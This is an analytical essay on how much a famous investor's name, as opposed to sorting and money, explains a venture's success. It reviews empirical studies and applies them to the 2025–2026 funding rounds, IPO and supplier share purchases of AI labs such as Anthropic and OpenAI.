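Almost any study of business connections can misjudge their effects, because people don't form connections at random. Hallen and Pahnke (2016), in *When Do Entrepreneurs Accurately Evaluate Venture Capital Firms' Track Records?*, interviewed founders and learned that almost every meeting with a venture firm had started with an introduction from a mutual acquaintance. A well-connected founder is therefore more likely to get a famous investor, and the same connections probably help with finding staff and customers.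 If the company then does well, a researcher may credit the investor with success that came from the founder's existing connections.

Companies with more experienced investors are more likely to go public, either because the investors help them (influence) or because experienced investors get to invest in better companies (sorting). In *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, Sørensen (2007) tried to separate the two explanations by using the fact that the company an investor ends up with depends partly on who else is in the market.

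An invented example shows how that helps. Two separate regions each have one strong, one middling and one weak start-up, and the two sets are equally good. In each region, the best start-up goes to the most experienced investor, the next best to the next most experienced, and so on.

| Start-up | Investor's earlier deals in region 1 | Investor's earlier deals in region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 20 |
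| Middling | 20 | 10 |
| Weak | 5 | 5 |

The two strong start-ups are equally good, but their investors have different amounts of experience. If start-ups like the first go public more often than those like the second, the investors' influence must be the reason. The two investors with 20 earlier deals backed start-ups of different quality, one middling and one strong, so any difference in those companies' outcomes must come from their quality. The method works only if the regions are otherwise alike and rival investors affect a company only by changing who invests in it.

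Sørensen found both effects, with sorting almost twice as important as influence in explaining why some companies were more likely to go public. So if companies with experienced investors went public 15 percentage points more often than the others, sorting would account for a little under 10 points and influence for a little over 5. Influence includes advice, supervision and introductions as well as the investor's name, so the name's share must be smaller, though we can't tell from Sørensen's split by how much. But the estimate compares more experienced investors with less experienced ones, so it is closer to a net endorsement effect than the comparison in Megginson and Weiss.

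Other research also finds that investors have some influence. *Venture Capital Reputation, Post-IPO Performance, and Corporate Governance* (Krishnan, Ivanov and colleagues, 2011) found that reputable investors chose better companies, but that those companies still performed better over the long run after going public, even after controls for that choice. Such controls cover only what researchers can measure, and an experienced investor may have noticed something else.

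The working paper *How Does Venture Capital Financing Improve Efficiency in Private Firms?* compares companies before and after they received venture capital. Those with more and less reputable investors were about equally efficient beforehand, but those with reputable investors improved more afterwards. Their sales grew more, and they cut some of their costs. The paper's explanation is that reputable investors supervise companies better. This seems more likely than endorsement to explain the lower costs, because a famous name might help a company win customers, but it is harder to see how it would make the company much cheaper to run. Reputable investors may still have picked companies that were already more likely to improve, since investors choose companies for their potential as well as their current efficiency.

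Sorting makes a backer's influence harder for researchers to measure, but it is also the reason for other investors to follow that backer into a deal. In the Bayesian example, the respected lead's investment changed the odds only because the lead was good at picking labs. Sørensen's result therefore makes it more plausible that other investors respond to a respected backer, even though it reduces the share of a company's success that the backer can take credit for.

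### Fame and track record

Researchers mostly measure an investor's reputation by its record. Hsu counted earlier deals, while *Venture capital reputation and investment performance* (Nahata, 2008) used an investor's share of the value of companies going public. But people who respond to an investor's name may have only a vague idea of its record.

Hallen and Pahnke tested how well founders knew venture firms' track records. They collected 1,278 ratings of 153 firms from TheFunded, a restricted website where 785 founders had rated the firms they had approached for money. They compared these ratings with an index of each firm's actual record, which included its age, the money it had raised and its success in taking companies public.

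Founders were worse at judging well-known firms. Hallen and Pahnke measured a firm's prominence by visits to its website, and estimated that the chance of an exactly correct grade fell from 29.0% for the least prominent firm to 17.3% for the most prominent. A random pick from the five grades would be right 20% of the time. The statistical evidence for the drop was borderline in their simplest model and stronger in fuller ones. Firms with better records did tend to be more prominent, with a correlation of 0.59, but founders seem to have relied on prominence instead of doing research. One founder reported doing no research on some investors because "they were marquee firms".

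Founders who could see other people's grades on the website were also less accurate. They were exactly right 20.0% of the time, compared with 25.4% for founders who graded a firm before anyone else had. The cascade models predict this difference, although it disappeared in some of Hallen and Pahnke's alternative tests.

Founders did a little better once a firm had offered them money, with 25.2% exactly right instead of 20.5%, though the difference was again borderline. Some told the interviewers that they only looked into an investor properly once it had shown interest. Professional investors who work with the same firms year after year probably know more than founders do. But a researcher weighing a job offer from an AI lab, or a journalist writing about its latest funding round, has less at stake than a founder about to sell part of a company, and might well judge the investor by its name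 alone. An investor could then have a large endorsement effect on such people without having earned it.

### From start-ups to frontier labs

The start-ups in these studies were tiny compared with today's AI labs. The offers in Hsu's sample averaged $7.86 million, at an average pre-money valuation of $20.6 million. Anthropic raised $30 billion in its Series G round, almost 4,000 times the average offer. A 14% discount on its pre-money valuation of $350 billion would have been $49 billion, more than the entire round. Any investor's name is very unlikely to have been worth that much to Anthropic, so Hsu's percentages shouldn't be applied to a company of its size.

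The biotechnology results suggest why. By the time of its Series G, Anthropic had a record to judge, as Cytogen did, but at its first large round it was closer to Invitron's position. Age and sales don't remove all the uncertainty, because investors in a lab with billions of dollars in revenue still have to guess whether its next models will justify what it spends on computing. A strategic partner that supplies the computing may have a better idea than most, so others could still learn something from its decision to invest more.

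The effect of an investor's name on an AI lab would be hard to measure, for the same reason as in biotechnology. Monsanto and American Cyanamid had skills and resources to offer as well as their names, and a cloud company that invests in a lab may also supply the computers the lab runs on. If the lab then raises more money, the name and the computers are both possible causes.

Sorting is probably an even bigger problem with large labs than with start-ups. A lab that already has dozens of willing investors can choose among them, so a famous name in a late round may be a result of the lab's success rather than a cause. Sørensen's method offers little help because it needs many companies and investors in comparable markets, and there are only a few frontier labs, which compete with one another and share many of their investors. There is no good reason to assume that influence accounts for the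 same third or so of the labs' success.

*Which ties matter when?*, another study of young biotechnology companies going public, proposes that investors' worries change with the stock market, and that this changes how much they value different kinds of endorsement. An endorsement that reassured investors in the 1990s might count for less in an AI boom where many of them mainly fear missing out, or for more if the boom ends.

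These studies also measure success by commercial outcomes such as valuations, sales and stock market listings. They don't test whether a prominent backer makes legislators friendlier to a company or the public more trusting of it. The investors were mostly venture firms and established companies, not sovereign funds, and a government's fund could affect legislators and the public in ways that a sample of venture deals wouldn't show.

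Hsu's method may be easier to apply to AI labs than the results. If a lab with several offers for the same round turned down a higher valuation to get a particular investor, that would be good evidence that it expected something besides money. The other terms of the offers would help show whether the lab wanted the investor's name, computers or advice.

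## Experiments that separate the name from the money

Founders who accept a lower price from a reputable investor can't find out how their company would have done with the higher offer. Researchers can't observe this either. To measure the effect of an investor's name, they need two groups of companies that differ only in that name, and such groups are rare because reputable investors and stronger companies tend to choose each other.

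Random assignment can isolate the effect of an investor's name. Suppose 1,000 people read about the same start-up, and half of them, chosen at random, also learn that a famous firm has invested. Both groups read about the same founders, product and bank balance, and the readers in the two groups differ only by chance. If 60 of the 500 who saw the name ask for a meeting, compared with 40 of the 500 who didn't, the name probably accounts for the extra 20.

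Famous investors don't choose companies at random, but government grant rankings allow a comparison that is almost as useful as a random experiment. If an agency ranks 20 companies and can fund eight, the eighth and ninth are probably about equally good, yet only the eighth gets a grant. Economists compare many companies just above and below such cutoffs, a method called regression discontinuity. This removes most of the bias from better companies being more likely to be chosen. But the eighth company gets money and official approval together, so researchers need other evidence to tell which mattered.

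### Angel investors and the names of earlier backers

AngelList, a website that introduces start-ups to investors, regularly emailed investors about companies that were raising money. Each email described the business and gave the amount it wanted and the amount it had raised so far. AngelList added the founders' backgrounds, the company's users and sales, and its existing investors only when it found each of these impressive enough. In the summer of 2013, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017), in *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, randomly left some of these additional details out. Every recipient could still see how much the company had raised, so the experiment varied what they knew about its backers independently of the amount.

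In a 2014 draft, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws report sending 16,981 emails about 21 start-ups to 4,494 investors. Of those who opened an email, 16.5% clicked to see more about the company. The ranges in the table are based on the draft's standard errors.

| Information in the email | Change in the click rate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' backgrounds | +2.2 percentage points | +0.2 to +4.2 |
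| Users and sales | +1.6 percentage points | −1.1 to +4.3 |
| Existing investors | +1.0 percentage point | −1.5 to +3.5 |

Backers' names had no detectable effect on the average investor, but the data can't rule out an increase of 3.5 percentage points in the click rate, which would be a rise of about a fifth. The data also can't rule out that names mattered as much as the founders' backgrounds.

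The effect also depended on whether investors had backed a start-up before. About 18% had not, and seeing the names of existing backers raised their click rate by about 7 percentage points. Among the rest, the estimated effect was almost zero. This is what the Bayesian example would predict, since people with good judgment of their own have less use for someone else's. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws point out that newcomers might also have a different investment strategy.

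The experiment was partly a test of cascades, and the experienced investors didn't behave as if they were in one. But the backers named in the emails ranged from well-known individuals such as Keith Rabois to start-up incubators, and few had the standing of Sequoia, so a more famous name might have had a larger effect. The experiment also measured only whether investors clicked. Anyone who clicked could see the backers on the company's page, so the results can't show whether names influenced the final decision. About 3% of clicks led to a reported investment, and the true rate is perhaps 6%, because AngelList learns of only half of the deals.

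Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws also checked how wrong their estimates would have been without random assignment. To do this, they compared different start-ups using only the emails that left nothing out. In this comparison, information about impressive founders seemed to raise clicks by 4.6 points, more than twice the experimental estimate, and information about users and sales seemed to raise them by 3.7 points instead of 1.6. Start-ups with good founders and growing sales probably also had better ideas, which investors were responding to. For backers' names, the two estimates were close, at 1.3 and 1.0 points.

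### Job seekers and top investors

A later experiment on AngelList's job site found a clear effect. For two months in early 2020, the site attached badges to some start-ups in its search results. One badge marked companies with money from any of 23 leading venture firms, including Sequoia and Founders Fund, and identified the firm by a past success, as in "Same Investor as Facebook". Another marked companies that had raised money in the past six months. The site randomly chose which users could see each kind of badge. Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors’ Reputation?*, analyzed 15,221 searches by 8,187 job seekers.

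The same start-up got about 30% more clicks and 67% more applications when job seekers could see the top-investor badge. The absolute numbers were small because people scroll past most search results. Applications rose by 0.29 percentage points, or about three for every 1,000 times a start-up appeared in the results. The badge for recent funding, by contrast, had no significant effect, but the researchers had less data on it, because only about 4% of search results were for recently funded companies, compared with 14% for companies with a top investor.

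This experiment also comes close to measuring a net endorsement effect. Job seekers who couldn't see the badges had no reason to think a start-up lacked investors, and presumably assumed it had average ones. The extra applications therefore reflect the difference between having a top investor and having an average one.

The badge worked better for younger companies, raising the chance of a click by 0.94 percentage points for start-ups that hadn't yet raised a Series B round and by 0.33 points for those that had. Stuart and colleagues found the same pattern among biotechnology companies, but sorting can't explain it here, because job seekers saw the same companies with and without the badge. The badge also didn't mainly attract weak candidates. Experienced applicants and graduates of top universities responded about as strongly as others, and start-ups were about as willing to talk to people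 who had applied after seeing the badge as to other applicants.

Some job seekers may have responded to the word "Facebook" and not to the investor. Four venture firms shared the Facebook badge, but users could see which firm it stood for by moving the mouse over it. Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues found that firms with the same badge had different effects, which suggests that at least some users looked. A bigger limitation is that AngelList doesn't record who gets hired. The badge may also have moved applicants between start-ups without bringing in more people overall. A company competing for staff would still benefit, but critics worried about the total number of people working in an industry would have less reason to object.

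### Government grants and stamps of approval

The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small companies in two phases. Phase 1 pays about $150,000 for early testing, and winners can later apply for about $1 million in Phase 2. The department ranks the applicants, and Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared companies on either side of the cutoff. In a 2014 draft, Howell estimates that for companies near the cutoff, a Phase 1 grant raised the chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

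That is strong evidence of crowding in. Venture capitalists may have taken the department's choice as a sign of quality, which would be certification, or the grant may have paid for work that made the company more attractive. Howell concludes that certification probably doesn't explain the effect and that companies used the money to build and test prototypes, which gave investors something to judge.

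One reason to agree is that the larger Phase 2 grant did much less. Howell's summary of the research, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, reports that it had no measurable effect apart from a small one on patents. If investors valued the department's approval, a second and bigger award should have impressed them more. This isn't decisive, because almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and Howell found that the companies that did apply tended to be the weaker ones.

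Phase 1 grants also helped companies more when they were short of cash. This fits both the money explanation and the certification explanation, because companies short of cash are often young and unknown, and certification should help such companies most.

Other researchers give more weight to the grant as a signal. Fremeth, Islam and Marcus found that clean-energy start-ups with prestigious government grants were 12% more likely to get venture capital than similar start-ups without them. They compared matched companies instead of companies near a cutoff, so the grant winners may have been better in ways the matching missed, and the winners also had more money.

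The cleanest test would give some companies approval but no money, and Santoleri and colleagues found a grant scheme that did this. Companies that won grants later did better on a wide range of measures, but companies that got only a "quality stamp" did not improve. This is direct evidence that official praise alone can be worth very little.

An investor's backing may still be worth more than a grant reviewer's. Grant reviewers don't lose money when they vouch for a bad company, so they would struggle to pass Megginson and Weiss's tests for a believable endorser. A venture firm that invests $100 million has more at stake. But the grant studies do show that follow-on capital can arrive because the first check paid for progress, regardless of who wrote it. This supports the replaceability defense, since any other investor with the same money could have paid for the same prototype.

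### When a powerful backer puts people off

China's government is a large investor in the country's venture capital and private equity funds. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) ran a large field experiment to learn how the firms that manage these funds feel about taking government money. The average firm disliked investors with government ties. It would give up nearly $70 million in potential investment to avoid them, according to *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research center.

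The best-performing private firms were the most averse to government money. Firms minded it less when it came from a local government rather than a provincial or central one, and in sectors the state already dominates. Fund managers mostly seemed to fear that officials would interfere for political reasons.

A government's money buys as much as anyone else's, so a firm that pays to avoid it must care who the investor is. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the government's name, because firms were also responding to the prospect of interference. It measured what the firms wanted, not how suppliers or other investors would react. And a Chinese fund manager has more to fear from Chinese officials than a US lab has from a foreign sovereign fund with a small stake.

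### Donors who give after someone else has

Charities often announce a large gift before asking the public for more. In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested this practice by writing to 3,000 households on behalf of a university. Some letters said the campaign already had 10% of the money it needed, and others gave higher figures, up to 67%. Raising the figure from 10% to 67% increased contributions almost sixfold.

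A gift to a campaign that fails does little good, so donors face much the same coordination problem as the traders in the model of currency attacks. List and Lucking-Reiley found that donors also gave more when the university promised to return their money if the campaign fell short, which fits this explanation. The explanation doesn't depend on who the early donor is, so the same seed money from anyone else should have worked about as well.

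Small early gifts from strangers can also attract more gifts. On the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) picked 200 new projects that had not yet received any money and donated to 100 of them. Of the supported projects, 70% later got money from other people, compared with 39% of the rest. In another experiment, doubling the initial help did not double the later success. So the first gift may matter mostly because it shows that somebody is interested.

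Their results for online petitions were less clear. Adding signatures to some of 200 petitions had no significant effect on how many other people signed. When van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the experiment on 400 petitions, with closer controls and a wider range of added signatures, people were more likely to sign petitions that had been given more signatures. The original experiment may have been too small to detect the effect.

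None of these donors had a famous name to follow, but some of those in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* (Karlan and List, 2018) did. TechnoServe, a nonprofit that works on poverty, sent letters asking for donations and saying that another donor would match them. Some letters named the matching donor as the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, while others called it anonymous. The letters that named the foundation raised more.

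This is close to a direct test of the replaceability defense's claim that money is all a backer contributes. The match was worth the same to TechnoServe whoever paid for it, yet the name still made a difference. However, an anonymous donor is an unusual replacement. Some people may have wondered why the donor was hiding, and a named but less famous foundation might have done nearly as well as the Gates Foundation.

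J-PAL, a research center that runs experiments on poverty, reports that offering a match in letters raised the share of people who gave from 0.5% to 0.9%. The average gift stayed the same. The increase combines the effects of the match and the name, so it probably overstates the effect of the name.

The Gates name worked best on people who had already given to other poverty charities the foundation supported. Karlan and List think donors took the name as a sign of TechnoServe's quality, though they can't rule out other explanations. Past donors to those charities may have had more reason to trust the foundation's judgment, or they may just have liked the foundation more.

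### Names without any new money

Researchers can also use prizes and author names to isolate the effect of status, by studying work that money can no longer change. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints leading biomedical scientists as investigators and pays for their research. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) studied articles that these scientists had published before their appointment. The institute's money came too late to improve those articles, so if other scientists started citing them more, the author's new status was a likely reason.

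Citations rose, but only slightly and for a short time. The increase was larger when the article's quality was harder to judge and when the scientist had been less well known. MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* adds that articles in new fields and lesser-known journals gained most. The researchers compared the winners' articles with carefully matched ones, but the institute doesn't choose winners at random and may have picked scientists whose work was about to become more popular anyway. In that case, the true effect would be even smaller.

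A short-lived effect can still matter to a company that is raising money. A year of extra attention may bring an article only a few more citations, but a lab could use it to close a funding round and would keep the money afterwards.

*Status, Quality, and Attention* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2011) found a larger effect among engineers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, used to announce new proposals by email. When it received unusually many, it replaced some authors' names with "et al.", whether or not they were well known. Simcoe and Waguespack could therefore compare how well-known authors' proposals did when their names were shown and when they were hidden.

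*Status, Quality, and Attention*, a study of proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, estimates that names explain up to three-quarters of the gap in publication rates between high-status and low-status authors. An earlier version, *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, put it at up to two-thirds. If the task force published 30% of proposals by well-known authors and 10% of the others, for example, names could account for up to 15 of the 20 percentage points under the later estimate. Hiding the names made no difference for proposals that had already passed a screening, so names may have worked mainly by getting busy engineers to read a proposal. If so, a famous investor might help an obscure lab get its first meeting with other investors but have little influence on what they decide after studying the accounts.

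### The results side by side

None of these researchers tested an AI lab. Their results still suggest which people are likely to respond to a lab's backers, and when.

| Study | Who responded | How uncertain quality was | Did the name matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws | Angel investors | Very uncertain: small, young start-ups | No clear effect on average, but a large one on people who had never invested |
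| Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues | Job seekers | Very uncertain for early start-ups, less so for later ones | Yes, especially for early start-ups |
| Howell | Venture capitalists | Very uncertain: untested energy technology | Probably not; the cash seems to explain the effect |
| Santoleri and colleagues | Anyone who could help the company do better | Probably uncertain: companies seeking research grants | No, when the approval came without money |
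| Colonnelli and colleagues | Chinese fund managers | Not relevant: they were judging the investor | Yes, government ties put off the average firm |
| List and Lucking-Reiley | Households | The main doubt was probably whether the campaign would reach its goal | Not tested; more seed money brought in more gifts |
| Van de Rijt and colleagues | Crowdfunding donors | Very uncertain: new projects without donors | Not tested; an early gift brought in more |
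| Karlan and List | Charity donors | Fairly uncertain for people who didn't know the charity | Yes |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Scientists | Varied between articles | Slightly and briefly, more when quality was uncertain |
| Simcoe and Waguespack | Internet engineers | High for new proposals, lower after screening | Yes, but not after screening |

Models of certification imply that names should matter most when quality is uncertain, and several of these results are consistent with that. But uncertainty isn't enough, because experienced angel investors and the venture capitalists in Howell's research were judging very young companies, and neither group clearly responded to the endorsement. The effect of a name also seems to depend on whether people can investigate for themselves and whether it is worth their while.

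### Why donors seem to follow names when investors don't

Someone who gives $20 to a charity has little reason to spend an evening reading its accounts, and will probably never know if the charity wastes the money. It is easier to rely on a trusted foundation's support. An investor puts in far more, can ask to meet the founders, and eventually finds out whether the company succeeded. The investor may still value a respected backer's opinion, but has much more information to consider alongside it.

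The behavior of the AngelList newcomers supports this explanation. They were investors, but they responded to backers' names much as donors responded to the Gates Foundation, so experience seems to matter more than whether someone expects to make a profit.

Wealthy donors also respond to such signals. For *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers*, Levin, Levitt and List wrote to more than 5,000 wealthy potential donors and found that evidence of a program's quality changed how much they gave but not whether they gave, and often took longer to have an effect. In the TechnoServe experiment, by contrast, more people gave but the average gift didn't change. So researchers who count only new donors or investors could miss the effect of an endorsement that persuades existing ones to give or invest more.

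The choice of names may explain part of the conflict. The Gates Foundation is one of the best-known charities in the world, and most of the backers in the AngelList emails were much less famous. Karlan and List also counted donations, while Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws counted clicks. The AngelList estimate for backers' names is so imprecise that both results could be right even if investors and donors respond in the same way.

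The angel experiment also leaves out two reasons why professional investors might follow a famous firm into an AI lab. Angels mostly invest their own money, so they don't have to answer to clients if the company fails. They also need to worry less about whether others will join, because a start-up can raise $1.3 million from a handful of investors. An experienced fund manager might therefore follow a famous backer whom an experienced angel would ignore.

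For AI labs, these experiments are probably most informative about job applicants. Like other start-ups, a young lab with no products has to persuade researchers to leave secure jobs, and the AngelList badges had their largest effect on companies at that stage. A backer's name would matter less to researchers who know the founders personally, and few applicants today would need an investor's endorsement to see Anthropic or OpenAI as a serious company. A new lab could test this by naming its backers in a random half of its job advertisements.

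## The record of AI funding rounds

Ordinary funding rounds are the closest thing to a test of whether prestigious investors raise a lab's valuation, because no frontier lab has hidden its backers' names from a random half of its bidders. Anthropic's rounds are the most useful because sales figures exist for every one since early 2025. If prestigious investors pushed up Anthropic's valuation, it might have risen faster than sales.

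Labs usually state their sales as a run rate, which scales recent sales up to a full year. Anthropic annualizes 28 days of usage fees and one month of subscription fees, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). Dividing a valuation by the run rate gives a multiple, the price investors paid for each dollar of yearly sales.

### Anthropic's price and its sales

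Lightspeed Venture Partners led Anthropic's Series E round in March 2025, at an announced valuation of $61.5 billion. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $1 billion in December 2024 and grew 30% over the next two months. The valuation had tripled by September, when Anthropic (2025) announced a Series F led by the investment firm ICONIQ. GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the Series G in February 2026, and in May Anthropic (2026) announced a Series H with four leads, including Sequoia.

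In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Seven technology companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the same price, according to 每经网's *谷歌、英伟达等七家公司承诺向Anthropic投资260亿美元* (2026).

| Date | Lead investors | Raised | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
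| March 2025 | Lightspeed | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | About $1.3 billion | 47 |
| September 2025 | ICONIQ | $13 billion | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | 37 |
| February 2026 | GIC, Coatue | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | None (public offering) | $81.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |

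The last valuation depends on which shares are counted. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives $1.10 trillion based on the shares outstanding after the offering, and $1.51 trillion after adding stock options, unvested staff shares and other claims. Post-money valuations in private rounds normally include such claims, so the larger figure is the fairer comparison. The smaller figure would give a multiple of 14.

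Between September 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold and its revenue run rate about sixteenfold, so sales growth can account for the whole rise in valuation. The steepest part of the rise also fits this explanation. In the 15 weeks between the Series G and the Series H, the valuation rose to 2.5 times its earlier level, while the run rate went from $14 billion to $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and over $47 billion in May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. An investor deciding in May had much new information unrelated to who led the February round.

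Rounds with more famous lead investors didn't have higher multiples either. Sequoia is probably the best-known venture firm that led any of these rounds, and the round it co-led had the lowest multiple of the four private ones.

### Why a falling multiple doesn't rule out an endorsement effect

Investors buy a share of future sales, so they pay more for each dollar of current sales when they expect fast growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), so the multiple would probably have fallen with any set of backers. The replaceability defense depends on whether it would have fallen further with less respected backers, which the table can't show.

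A modest effect would also be easy to miss. The Series H investors bought 6.7% of the company for $65 billion, at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion. If less famous leads had agreed on a valuation 10% lower, $810 billion, the multiple would have been 19 instead of 21, which would look like part of the same decline. But the $65 billion would have bought 7.4% of the company, and the extra 0.7% was worth more than $6 billion at the actual valuation.

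Dividing a lab's valuation by its sales can hide an endorsement effect entirely if the endorsement helped to produce the sales. Suppose a respected backer's name brings a young lab money it couldn't otherwise have raised, and spending that money on computing increases its sales by 20%. If investors apply the same multiple as before, the valuation also rises by 20%, but the multiple is unchanged despite the backer's influence.

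It is more plausible that spending the money caused growth in early rounds than in recent ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Spending the money raised in 2026 therefore can't have caused much of that year's growth. The money may have helped indirectly, since a supplier or a large customer can sign a long contract more comfortably with a company that has so much cash.

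An endorsement can also increase the amount a lab raises without changing the price. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research* (2025) reports that Anthropic is believed to have wanted only $2 billion in its Series E before it took $3.5 billion. Less than two months earlier, Google had invested $1 billion, and two months before that, Amazon had doubled its investment to $8 billion. This sequence is consistent with crowding in, but Anthropic's revenue had also grown tenfold in 2024, which could have attracted the same investors.

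The rounds are harder to compare because their leads already held shares in Anthropic. GIC and Coatue had both invested in the Series F before they led the Series G, and all four leads of the Series H had invested at a $380 billion valuation three months earlier. They knew the company better than a newcomer would and invested more at the higher price, but that price also raised the value of their existing shares. Since they were already investors, any endorsement effect should have begun before they became leads.

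The public offering gave outsiders their first chance to set Anthropic's price, and they disagreed widely about it. Over the summer, investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). The research firm New Constructs thought the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). So investors still had plenty of room to be influenced by one another, even about a lab with a run rate of $81 billion.

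Certification should shrink the discount that buyers get when a company goes public. Megginson and Weiss found an average first-day rise of 7.1% for companies with venture capital. Anthropic had very distinguished backers, yet its shares closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Buyers of the $81.3 billion of shares had gained about $14 billion by the close.

Anthropic may have accepted the discount in order to choose its shareholders. Bankers told investors that the company would give priority to existing backers, according to The Straits Times, and a company can only choose among buyers if the price is low enough that they want more shares than it is selling. Anthropic would then resemble the founders in Hsu's survey, who gave up a higher valuation to get the investor they wanted. But the banks may just have been cautious, since the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 13% from its October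 peak.

The company seems to have thought a famous name could still help. Orders were already at six times the supply of shares when it planned a live-streamed investor event with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, which had invested in the Series G.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and MGX

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, when OpenAI had no commercial product, and became its exclusive cloud provider. The investment was about seven times what donors had given the nonprofit. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft announced another investment, which news reports put at $10 billion.

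Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was a much better opportunity for certification. Other investors then had little evidence about OpenAI's prospects, and Microsoft had engineers who could judge the research, whereas by 2023 anyone could try ChatGPT. But as with Monsanto and Invitron, Microsoft provided practical help along with its name, in this case the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. Few other companies could have supplied those, and one of them, Google, had its own AI labs. The replaceability defense would therefore have been weak for Microsoft in 2019 even if nobody had cared about its name.

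Microsoft's backing also distinguishes OpenAI less from its rivals now that Microsoft backs Anthropic too. Nolan (2026) reports that in late 2025 Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia committed $10 billion.

MGX, the investment firm that Abu Dhabi launched with the sovereign fund Mubadala as a founding partner, allows a rough comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI because it co-led a funding round at each within two months. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX co-led Anthropic's Series G and OpenAI's $122 billion round, and joined a $20 billion round at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. OpenAI's round closed in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (Fortune, 2026).

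Investors paid much more for OpenAI than for Anthropic relative to revenue. OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter, nearly $1 billion more than Anthropic, according to a headline on 每经网. If those figures are multiplied by four to estimate annual revenue, OpenAI was valued at about 37 times revenue and Anthropic, at its February valuation, at about 20 times. If MGX's name had largely determined what others would pay, the two multiples should have been closer. The comparison is crude, since the labs have different customers and may count sales through cloud companies differently, and it can't show what either would have been worth without MGX. But it does suggest that investors based their valuations mainly on something other than MGX's name.

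Critics object to Gulf money on political grounds, but MGX's financial stake also makes its praise less convincing by Megginson and Weiss's second test. At the close of the first day of trading, MGX had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares. It did, however, keep buying in the Series H and again in the public offering.

### Suppliers who buy shares

Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to seven companies in a private placement (a sale to chosen buyers) alongside its public offering. All seven belong to its supply chain. The amounts and business ties come from Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the final prospectus.

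| Buyer | Shares bought | Business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Sells it cloud computing and chips |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | Sells it chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Sells it chips under an agreement from July |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Leases it chips for about $125.2 billion over five years |
| Micron | $1 billion | One of three makers of a type of memory it depends on |
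| Microsoft | $1 billion | Has cloud contracts worth at least $47.2 billion through June 2033 |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | Belongs to TSMC, which manufactures the chips |

The buyers received Class N shares, which have the same financial value as ordinary shares but generally carry no vote, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). So they weren't paying for a say in how Anthropic is run, but ordinary shareholders have little say either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust generally elects most of the board.

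A supplier can profit from buying shares that it thinks are overpriced. Suppose a chip maker keeps $6 of profit from every $10 of sales. It buys $10 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends an extra $10 billion on its chips as a result. The chip maker earns $6 billion on those chips, so it profits overall if the shares are worth more than $4 billion. A pension fund making the same investment would need the shares to be worth $10 billion, so its purchase would show that it thinks the price is fair. The chip maker's purchase shows only that it values the shares at more than $4 billion.

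This depends on the investment leading to extra orders. If the lab would have bought the same chips anyway, the chip maker also needs the shares to be worth $10 billion. Anthropic had enough cash to buy $26 billion of computing without these investors. But *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it has also promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing, nearly seven times what Mowshowitz found it had on hand. Suppliers hoping to collect all of that have a reason to keep the company financially healthy.

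The terms of the placement weaken the signal further. The seven companies agreed to pay whatever the public paid, so they endorsed Anthropic's shares but not at any particular price. At least $12.5 billion of the purchases came from earlier agreements, with Google exercising an option and AMD meeting part of a commitment in its supply contract. Cape Fear Advisors suspect that Nvidia's $10 billion also stems from a 2025 agreement. The buyers didn't promise to hold the shares for a set period either, though the law restricts how soon they can resell them.

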